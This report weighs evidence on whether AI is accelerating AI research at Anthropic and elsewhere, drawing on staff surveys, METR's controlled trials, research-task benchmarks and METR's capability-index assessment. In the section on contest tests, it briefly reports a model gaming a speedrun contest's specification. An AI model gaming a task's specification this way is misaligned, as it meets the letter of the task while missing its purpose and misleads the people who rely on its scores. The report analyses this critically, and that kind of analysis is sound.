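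Some evidence in METR's survey, however, suggests that AI tools provide more than a slight benefit. The median respondent would have given up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because the answers varied enormously.

METR suggests that future surveys inside AI companies ask managers or people who study productivity, because they may be less biased about individual gains. Greenblatt would rather ask employees who understand the different meanings of uplift, even if they aren't a representative sample.

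### Is the rise more trustworthy than the level?

If people always exaggerate their uplift by the same factor, the ratio between two surveys is still correct. For example, if staff always report twice their real uplift, real uplifts of 1 and 2 would appear as 2 and 4. Both figures would be too high, but they would correctly show that uplift had doubled.

This works only if the surveys reach similar people, ask the same thing and contain the same error. Anthropic's surveys don't meet these conditions well. In February, Anthropic deliberately included infrastructure and maintenance staff, whereas its earlier surveys had concentrated on heavy users. Heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 had reported a median of 2 in November 2025, the same as the mixed group reported for the better model three months later. Some of the jump in March may therefore have come from returning to a group that gets more out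 of AI.

The exaggeration may also grow over time. Better models let people do more low-value tasks, which widens the gap between speed and value. People also forget what working without AI was like. The Anthropic employee who hadn't written code for about five months can't have been a very reliable judge of how long a project would take without AI.

There is better evidence that uplift rose at all. METR asked respondents the same question about different years, and the median answer was 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026, and a forecast of 2.5 for March 2027. The same people answered for each year, though their 2025 answers came from memory. Greenblatt's estimates also rise, from about 1.3 for Opus 4.5 to 1.55 for Mythos. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured the gain on one task. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved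 in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speedup of 1.8.

Uplift therefore almost certainly rose, but the sources disagree on how much. Greenblatt's estimates imply that it grew by about a fifth between two models, while the March poll implies that it doubled over a shorter interval. The twelvefold figure would require a further tripling since March, and is almost five times the central estimate of 2.5 that Kwa derived from code output in the spring. The twelvefold figure is reasonable evidence that Anthropic's staff find the newest models much more useful than Mythos, but it is too informal to show how much more.

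### What researchers expected in 2025

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), after inviting 182 people. They held the interviews in August and September 2025, before most of these surveys. Seven participants worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies and nine were academics.

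Most of the 25 researchers described a similar path. AI would first make researchers faster while people remained the bottleneck, then handle parts of a project under human direction, and eventually run whole research cycles by itself. Twenty named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

They disagreed about how hard the path would be. Company researchers mostly thought steady improvement would be enough, while academics more often expected to need conceptual breakthroughs. One former company researcher said this was because people inside the companies had seen progress at first hand and watched earlier objections fail. More sceptical participants pointed out that companies have investors to impress, and some at the companies said strong believers are more likely to join them. The same selection probably affects staff surveys, since the people reporting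 an uplift of 4 or 12 belong to the group that already expected large gains.

Fifteen participants distinguished coming up with good research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Anthropic's staff described much the same division in 2026, listing taste, verification and managing ambiguous week-long tasks among Mythos's weaknesses.

Field and colleagues also asked what would count as a sign of rapid acceleration. By late 2026, researchers had seen some of these signs:

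- **A time horizon of 40 hours.** One company researcher expected this to take about five more doublings of four months each, which pointed to spring 2027. By November 2026, the best models could finish some tasks that take a person a working week, so this milestone arrived, or very nearly did, several months early.
- **Ten thousand lines of code, all correct.** AI now writes far more code than this, but "all correct" is a demanding condition. Anthropic's staff rated Claude's code as roughly equal to human code in May 2026, and human code has bugs.
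- **Training a model with seven billion parameters almost entirely autonomously.** The closest case in Anthropic's account is a project from April 2026 in which Claude agents designed and ran their own experiments on an AI safety problem. That is similar in autonomy, but people chose the problem and the scoring, and it was a different task.
- **A tenfold uplift for AI researchers.** Anthropic has reached this only if the informal figure of 12 is about right. On Greenblatt's estimate for Mythos, it was still far away in April.
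- **Keeping the most capable models internal.** Half of the 20 participants with a clear view expected companies to do this with models that could meaningfully speed up AI research, most often to protect a competitive advantage. Anthropic did restrict Mythos to selected partners in April 2026, but the reason it gave was the model's hacking ability.

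## Controlled trials and tests on research tasks

Researchers can time people working with and without AI instead of asking them how much faster it makes them. METR did this in early 2025 and found that AI slowed experienced programmers down, though they believed it was speeding them up. The tools have changed so much since then that the result is out of date, and the experiment is hard to repeat because programmers are reluctant to work without AI. AI companies also test their models directly on research tasks, and the scores have risen steeply.

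### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 16 developers who regularly contributed to open-source projects. On average, the developers had five years' experience with their project, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. The developers listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

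The coin flip stopped developers from saving AI for the tasks that suited it. Fixing the list in advance also mattered, because someone with AI may write longer code or split one job into three, which raises the usual output counts even if no more work gets done. The trial measured time instead:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

Developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages gave a 34% slowdown, but the AI-allowed tasks were slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% estimate corrects for that. The trial is good evidence that early-2025 AI wasn't speeding these developers up, but the wide interval leaves the size of the slowdown uncertain.

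Before the tasks, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that AI had cut it by 20%. Experts who read a description of the study made less accurate forecasts, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The developers believed AI had given them an uplift of 1.25, but the actual uplift was about 0.84, so they overestimated it by a factor of about 1.5. If respondents to Anthropic's March 2026 poll overestimated by the same factor, their median answer of 4 would correspond to an actual uplift of about 2.7. There's no particular reason to expect the same error from different people using much better tools, but it shows how far off a sincere answer can be. The developers misjudged AI's effect even though their forecasts distinguished long tasks from short ones fairly well.

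### Why AI slowed these developers down

The researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They also spent a somewhat larger share idle.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI and so may have used it where it didn't help. They knew their projects very well, and the slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complicated. The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The AI also lacked the unwritten knowledge that people pick up over years on a project.

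Some of this applies to AI companies, which also have large codebases and people who know them well. But research involves many small, new scripts too, and Becker and colleagues thought AI might speed up that kind of work substantially even in 2025.

An older and simpler tool had done better in a much larger set of trials. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines randomised experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, with 4,867 developers in all. Those given an assistant that suggests code completions finished 26% more tasks, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so anything from 6% to 46% is plausible. The number of tasks finished can rise without more work getting done, so this result doesn't contradict METR's. But it does make generalising from METR's 16 experts on mature projects to programmers as a whole risky.

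The result also went out of date quickly. One participant, who works on the LessWrong forum's code, wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that AI might well have slowed them down in early 2025, but that they found a slowdown much harder to believe a few months later, with better models.

### The February 2026 follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects, some of them smaller and newer than before. METR (2026) published the estimates in February, along with a warning not to trust them:

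| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 in the first trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| The 10 who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| The 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

An 18% cut in time is an uplift of about 1.2. Both new intervals include zero, so on these figures alone, AI might still have made no difference. METR nevertheless thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than in early 2025, mainly because of what participants told it. In its progress report for that winter, METR used a stronger phrase, "material acceleration".

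Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and those who expected the most from AI were the most likely to decline. Among those who took part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours and that would otherwise take 20.

In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 75% on the other four. Doing all ten takes 20 hours without AI and 12.8 hours with it, a cut of 36%. If the developer keeps the four tasks where AI saves the most time out of the trial, the measured cut is only 10%, even if fair coin flips decide which of the remaining six are done with AI.

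The bias can also arise after tasks are randomly assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the slowest tasks, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is. METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the speed-up. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

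Other problems could bias the results in either direction. Developers who run several agents at once, or do something else while an agent works, can't easily say how long one task took. Some also said the quality of their finished work, such as how many tests or how much documentation they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI.

METR has considered several new designs. One would pay participants more for shorter, more intensive sessions, which should reduce refusals. Another would assign each person to use AI for all tasks or for none. This would stop people from picking tasks, but more of them might refuse to join, and the trial would need more participants for the same precision.

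### From finished tasks to released software

Timing individual tasks can also make AI look more useful than it is to an organisation. METR's first trial counted the time developers spent on their own tasks, including changes they made after a colleague's review, but not the time the colleague spent reviewing.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records from 718 companies that adopted AI tools at different times. Both coding assistants and agents made people more productive at coding, but software output rose by less. With agents, reviews took longer, received more comments and led to revisions more often.

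Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found the same pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. Developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from code completion to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits and worked on 50% more projects, but put out only 30% more releases, meaning finished versions made available to users. Four app marketplaces had more new apps, but total use of new apps didn't rise.

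Neither study is a randomised trial, and people may adopt a tool just as they are about to become busier. Demirer and colleagues addressed this by matching developers on their previous 12 weeks of activity and checking that adopting other kinds of coding tools had no such effect. Both studies support Narayanan's view that the work between tasks holds back progress. But they cover ordinary software development, and a researcher who runs an experiment once and reads the result may need far less review than a company shipping a product.

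### Anthropic's tests of research skill

Tests of models on research tasks avoid the problem of people refusing to work without AI, but tasks that models fail have become much harder to find. On CORE-Bench, where models have to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, success rose from about 20% of tasks in 2024 to nearly all of them 15 months later. Anthropic has published three results that come closer to original research.

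**Speeding up code.** Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

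Anthropic warns against reading the score of 52 as a speed-up of real training, because the score depends on how inefficient the original code was. Adding a pointless delay that doubled the original code's running time would roughly double every model's score. Comparing the models is still fair because they all started from the same code, and the comparison shows a very large improvement in under a year.

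**Running a whole project.** The second result comes from the April 2026 project in which Claude agents ran their own experiments. The problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score is the share of a performance gap that the method recovers:

share recovered = (result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The task was to close the gap between how well the weak supervisor does on its own and how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of this gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, using about 800 hours of combined working time and $18,000 of computing power. If the gap ran from 60% to 80%, the humans' result would be 64.6% and the agents' 79.4%.

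The agents also proposed their own hypotheses and shared findings with one another, so this work involves much more of the research process than speeding up code does. But 800 hours is about ten times what two people work in a normal week, and it isn't known how far the people would have got with ten weeks. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, which is a serious limitation for the acceleration reading because a discovery speeds up AI progress only if it works on the models a company is building.

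**Choosing the next step.** The third test is about judgment. Anthropic found 129 moments in its researchers' Claude Code sessions when someone had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the person's choice was better. It rated the model's suggestion better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos.

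The comparison favored the models because Anthropic had picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. Taking both figures at face value, a model would make the better suggestion more than half the time only if over two thirds of a researcher's decisions were as bad as those in the first set. The judging was also uneven, because the judge was told how the researcher's choice had turned out but had to guess how the model's would have. The rise from 51% to 64% suggests that Claude's judgment is improving, but it is still well short of a good researcher's.

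### When the easy improvements are gone

Anthropic's code-speedup task starts from code with a lot of room for improvement. In July, METR (2026) gave agents a harder task of the same kind, asking them to beat the record in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard in the shortest time. Contestants had cut the record to 85.56 seconds by March 2026.

METR compared the agents with human experts using an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and an expert would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the expert on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. METR estimated from interviews with two frequent contributors that a person needs about 16 hours, or very roughly $2,500, to achieve a further 1% improvement.

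METR spent more than $10,000 on agents and measured expenditure horizons between zero and about $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but it disappeared when METR reran their final versions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but a horizon of $3,000 corresponds to a gain of about 1.2%, or one second off the record. METR concluded that agents working alone weren't having a dramatic effect on this problem, though they might still help people a great deal.

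METR compares research to picking apples to explain why an agent that is cheaper than a person for the first $3,000 wouldn't give the same gain if it were run again. Agents quickly and cheaply pick the apples they can reach and then slow down, while people can reach higher ones at a steadier rate. On this account, a model can be far better than a person at improving fresh code and still add little to code that experts have already improved. Experts have probably already worked over an AI company's most important training code, but the company must also have plenty of neglected code where an agent could do well.

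Results began to change with the next generation of models. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a forum post, describes a similar contest to train a small image classifier quickly. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made mostly marginal gains, largely by cutting passes through the training data from 10.5 to between 9 and 9.75. Claude Fable built on a stronger solution that the other two couldn't improve, and set a record. It also gamed the specification, meeting the letter of the task but missing its purpose. Someone therefore has to read the winning code before scores on such contests can be trusted.

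Automatic checks can pass inadequate work even when a model doesn't game them. In SWE-bench Verified, models fix real bugs in open-source projects, and automatic tests check the fixes. *METR's Notas de investigación*, the Spanish index of its research notes, includes a March 2026 finding that the projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed.

### Google's and OpenAI's internal scores

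Two other companies have reported rising scores on research tasks. Google's models went from completing 27% of an internal set of 74 machine-learning tasks to completing about half. Outsiders can't inspect the tasks, so they can't tell how closely they resemble the work of Google's researchers, or whether the tasks that models still fail include the most important ones.

OpenAI introduced a self-improvement index with GPT-5.6 in July 2026, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%. The index covers finding faults in research systems, speeding up the low-level code that runs on AI chips, improving training recipes, running experiments and helping to improve another model, according to *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), an explainer on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网). OpenAI hasn't published the full tasks, their weights or the formula that combines them, so the 57.9% isn't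 a pass rate and doesn't mean that AI is 58% of the way to recursive self-improvement. The 16-point gain could reflect progress on every kind of task, or a large jump on chip code and little elsewhere.

虎嗅网 also proposes a more demanding test, which is whether an improved system is better at making the next improvement. A feedback loop that gains strength would require this. An experimental system called AIDE² ran for eight days without supervision and produced seven successively better versions, which also did better on new tasks. But there was no evidence that later versions were better than earlier ones at improving a system.

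Owen (2026) concludes in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that AI cannot yet do so, based on early results from a test called InnovationEval. This finding is compatible with a large uplift, as is a "no" to Anthropic's survey question about replacing junior researchers.

### A trial on a fixed task

A controlled trial measures how much more people get done with AI, which is the quantity in dispute, but it is slow. If time horizons double every four months and a trial takes a year to run and publish, the tools it tested will have about an eighth of the time horizon of the newest ones when the results appear. A company can test a new model on research tasks before releasing it. But someone has to choose each task's goal and find a way to score the answer, and people still mostly do those parts of research. Rising scores are good evidence that AI can take over more of the other work, but they are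 a poor guide to how much faster research as a whole goes.

METR combined the two designs in a pilot published on 30 November 2026. All participants had eight hours of active working time to make the same script run faster, which was a script for fine-tuning a model (training it further for a particular purpose). METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The 1.8-fold speed-up between those two models comes from this pilot.

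The pilot had only one task and nobody had to work without AI, so participants couldn't hold back the tasks where AI would help most. But without a no-AI group, the pilot can't show the uplift over having no AI. That uplift would be 1.8 multiplied by the speedup from Opus 4.6 on this task, which the pilot didn't measure. The total would be 2.7 if Opus 4.6 makes people 1.5 times as fast, and 5.4 if it makes them three times as fast.

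The task is also close to the kind that suits AI best, because it has a clear goal and a running time that is easy to measure. A gain by a factor of 1.8 on this task probably overstates the gain across a researcher's whole week. But the two models were released only about four months apart, and both groups already had a capable agent. Even a third of that gain across all research work, a factor of about 1.27, would be a substantial improvement for one change of model.

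## Anthropic's capability index and METR's assessment of it

Trials and research tests measure how much AI helps with particular pieces of work. Anthropic also tracks how fast its models improve overall, using an internal index called the AECI. By that measure, they have improved nearly twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before. METR spent eleven weeks at the company studying this speed-up and concluded that it was probably real and mostly due to AI. Outsiders can partly check that the pace rose, but they have much less evidence about the cause because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

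### Anthropic's statements from April to November 2026

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, describing its tests and the risks it found. In the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company judged itself well short of the doubling that its policy treats as a dramatic acceleration. Mythos was a large jump on Anthropic's capability index, but the company attributed the part it could explain to specific advances that human researchers had made without meaningful help from the models of the time. It said it would keep watching for later gains that AI might have caused.

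In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

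METR's complaint is reasonable, because 1.97 is only 1.5% short of 2 and nobody can measure the pace of AI progress that precisely. Anthropic's public wording matched its central estimate, but many readers would have taken it to mean that the company was still some way from 2. In its companion review of the Risk Report, METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, and differs from Anthropic mainly over whether those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. METR (2026) had made a related complaint in May, that the February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

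The August report also covered an unreleased model, which Anthropic called Model 2. Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, says Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for the later Mythos 5. Since the newer Mythos scored lower than the older one, a gap of a few points may mean little, though Model 2's lead is larger. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may have built Model 2 for specialised internal work, or held it back because it was dangerous or might help competitors. Anthropic had the model in July, but any chart of released models would have omitted it.

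According to Mowshowitz, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, in late September, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and the card for a Haiku model, also that autumn, put it at about 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 followed in November. The first figure was a minimum, and the step from 1.7 to 1.9 came from adding more unreleased models to the same trend, so these numbers don't show the pace climbing from 1.5 to 1.9 within a few weeks. Anthropic's private estimate in August was already higher than either card's figure.

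In early November, Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, Cotra reports. Companies use a prospectus to warn investors of anything that might go wrong, so "may" doesn't commit Anthropic to much. The warning is also good advertising for a company whose value depends on how far its technology advances. Even so, the statement was a change from seven months earlier, when Anthropic had put itself "well short" of the threshold.

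### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its assessment on 5 November 2026. The fullest summary of its figures is Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of two to three full-time staff inside Anthropic. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and went through internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

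METR saw far more than outside researchers usually do. According to a list quoted by Mowshowitz, it saw separate measurements for pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for each, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts of a future model's performance. But Lorica notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. For those models, it had to rely largely on scores that Anthropic had measured.

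METR's main public measurement is a ratio of two slopes on the AECI:

acceleration = (points gained per year since October 2025) ÷ (points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025)

METR estimates this ratio at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that ratio, Anthropic made almost as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. The public index gives a similar ratio of 1.7, with Anthropic's rate rising from about 13 to about 22 points a year. The acceleration therefore isn't simply a product of data that only Anthropic has, but the public index isn't independent confirmation, because the AECI is a version of the ECI and follows many of the same models.

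The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 can't settle whether the pace has doubled, because 2 is near its middle. It excludes an unchanged pace, but only if METR set up the analysis correctly. When METR varied its analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. There is only about a year of data after the bend, so a few models can change the slope a great deal.

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two interpretations of the gap:

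- Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated. In that case, part of the apparent acceleration is a correction, and 1.9 is too high.
- Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. In that case, other companies' scores are a poor guide to the ability of their models, and comparing Anthropic only with itself is fairer.

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and said that a speedup of 1.3 times or 3 times wouldn't surprise it. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment held this view. The judgment also rests on the redacted evidence, so readers can't check it against the index alone.

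It applies to well-specified tasks, a condition that was easy to miss in the news coverage. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR did not claim that the company releases models twice as often or finishes projects in half the time, though a reader could take AP's wording to mean either.

### How much of the acceleration was due to AI

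METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and stresses that this is substantially uncertain. The figure is a share of the increase in pace, not of Anthropic's total progress. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, which is 40% of all current progress. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.2.

More generally, if R is the new pace as a multiple of the old one and s is AI's share of the acceleration, then

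pace without AI = 1 + (1 − s) × (R − 1)

Dividing R by this gives the factor by which AI multiplies the pace. Some of METR's figures, and a lower share for comparison, give:

| New pace | AI's share of the acceleration | Pace without AI | AI multiplies the pace by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 80% | 1.06 | 1.23 |
| 1.4 | 80% | 1.08 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.20 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 80% | 1.40 | 2.14 |

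At the low end of the range, AI brings a year's progress forward by a couple of months, and at the high end, AI alone more than doubles the pace. The calculation assumes that Anthropic would at least have kept up its old pace without AI. If ideas are getting harder to find, its pace might have dropped instead, and AI would then account for more than the whole acceleration.

METR doesn't think AI was the main cause from the start. Other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and Cotra reads METR as saying that AI is mostly the reason the pace is *still* high. The index would not show this change of causes. In an invented example, the pace starts at 1, and in late 2025 a new training method adds 0.7 and AI adds 0.3. A year later, the method has produced most of its gains and adds only 0.2, while AI adds 0.8. The pace is 2 at both times, and the trend is a straight line throughout.

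So METR must have based its 80% on something other than the slope, such as how Anthropic's researchers work or where particular improvements came from. Cotra says Anthropic redacted the reasons. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) stresses that METR cited no decisive evidence about the cause. That is a fair description of the public text, but it doesn't show how strong the private evidence was.

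### Training compute and Kaplan's figures

After seeing Anthropic's data, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. This considerably narrows the possible explanations, since Todd had considered a large increase in training compute one of the more plausible ones for the jump at Mythos.

A month later, in his essay of 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that many had needed considerably less and that outside estimates had typically been too high. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, made the same point that day, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports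 that McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Without that clarification, the figure might have meant little, because companies had been increasing their spending most on reinforcement learning.

A common outside estimate is that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4 in 2022. A developer that started there and tripled its training compute every year would have passed 10^26 during 2024 and reached well over 10^27 by 2026. Most of Anthropic's recent models used far less compute than that, yet they are far better than GPT-4. Kaplan explains this by saying that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years.

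The 10^26 figure is limited evidence for two reasons. First, it covers only "most" models, and the exceptions may include those that did the most to bend Anthropic's trend upwards. Replying to backslashN, the forum commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, could have used more than 10^26 operations. Second, the figure measures how much compute models used, while the argument is about a change in the rate of progress. If algorithms were already the main source of progress before October 2025, their dominance can't explain why progress sped up afterwards. METR's finding is stronger evidence because METR compared how fast training compute grew in the two periods.

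Compute can also speed up progress when researchers use it to try out ideas, outside the final training run. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A company that doubled its computing power for experiments might find better methods sooner, even if AI gave its researchers no help. Those methods would count as algorithmic progress, but the extra compute would not be counted in the training compute of the finished models. In its set of measurements for the pace of AI development, Anthropic now proposes that companies publish how they divide their compute, which would help outsiders judge how large this effect is.

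### What the index picks up that pretraining loss misses

Kaplan wrote his essay in reply to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had published OpenAI's pretraining losses going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan answered with Anthropic's own loss curve and an argument that loss alone is a poor measure of progress. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from a Japanese news site, gives the examples:

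| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

Each company measures loss with its own code, so the values can't be compared between companies, although the slopes can. At OpenAI, teaching a model to reason raised the AECI from 127 to 149 with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had by far the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scored 12 points below o3. Loss alone therefore doesn't reflect most of the progress of late 2024 and early 2025.

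Kaplan also argues that developers could shift the measured loss by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test, and that a limit based on loss would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. He would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Comparing the two curves shows which stage of training improved. If the AECI rises while loss stays flat, the gain came after pretraining; if loss also drops, better pretraining contributed. The curves don't show whether people or AI found the improvement, so they are less useful for judging how much AI contributed.

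Kaplan's charts end with three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors, according to 机器之心, and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released. METR had finished its work at Anthropic by then, so the November model is a small test of whether the faster pace would last. If the pace had lasted, one would expect a clear jump like this one. The jump came partly from pretraining, which makes it harder to attribute the whole acceleration to reinforcement learning.

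### Was the earlier pace unusually slow?

A large ratio of recent pace to earlier pace can result from a fast recent pace or a slow earlier one. METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, so the baseline combines two periods with different training methods.

Epoch AI's industry-wide rates, 6 ECI points a year without reasoning training and 14 with it, show how much this could matter. A company that spent eleven months at the lower rate and eight at the higher one would average 9.4 points a year. If it then continued at 14, its rate would be 1.5 times that average. That ratio is the bottom of METR's interval, and the company would reach it without any help from AI or any change of pace after the switch to reasoning training.

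The switch to reasoning models doesn't fully explain Anthropic's record. On the public index, Anthropic's models gained about 13 points a year in the baseline period, well above 9.4, and then about 22, which is still about 1.6 times the 14 points a year of the best reasoning models. The switch probably inflates METR's ratio somewhat, but something else would have to account for the rest, possibly the delayed boost from large-scale reinforcement learning that nostalgebraist proposed.

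METR partly answers this objection with the ratio of 1.4 for all developers. Some acceleration remains in that comparison even though OpenAI's earlier jump raises the baseline. METR also acknowledges that causes other than AI were probably at work in late 2025, when a delayed boost from reinforcement learning would have arrived. But the objection is incomplete without a reason why the boost would have lasted until October 2026. Cotra describes the baseline as the previous twelve months, whereas METR's stated baseline goes back to March 2024. A doubling against Cotra's baseline would be much harder to explain away, because most of that period would fall within the reasoning era.

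The choice of baseline also affects whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold, which compares progress with the company's fastest extended pace before AI contributed significantly. The AECI rose by ten points in the eight months between the releases of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or about 15 points a year. If that stretch counts as the fastest, and if the AECI's average over the whole baseline was near the public index's 13 points a year, a ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1.65. Anthropic could still meet the threshold if it expected a doubling but had not yet observed one.

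### Unreleased models and saturated benchmarks

The case for a lasting acceleration depends on models that the public can't use, which is why Mowshowitz emphasizes internal models so heavily. The forecaster Peter Wildeford drew the same conclusion from METR's assessment. He added that AI companies also get more out of the same model because they run it with far more compute than outside users can.

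Including unreleased models is reasonable, since the question is how fast Anthropic is advancing, not how fast it releases products. But the analyst has to date all the models the same way. Suppose a company's models gain 24 points in the twelve months between two releases, and the company finished the later model three months before releasing it. Dating both models by release gives a rate of 24 points a year. Dating only the later model by when it was finished shortens the interval to nine months and raises the rate to 32 points a year, an increase of a third that comes entirely from the dating. Kaplan's chart now lets outsiders see where the internal models fall, though they still can't test them.

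Saturation can distort the index in either direction. Having too few hard tasks can hide an acceleration, as with METR's old task suite. It also makes the best models' scores depend on the few benchmarks that remain hard, and if these resemble what the developer trains on, progress looks faster than it is. METR's range from 1.1 to 2.9 gives some sense of how much the result depends on choices like these.

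### Only well-specified tasks

METR limits its main estimate to well-specified tasks, so its finding leaves out much of what researchers do. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning is hard to apply to work such as choosing a new research direction. An index built mostly on checkable tasks could therefore rise twice as fast as before while the models' judgment improved no faster.

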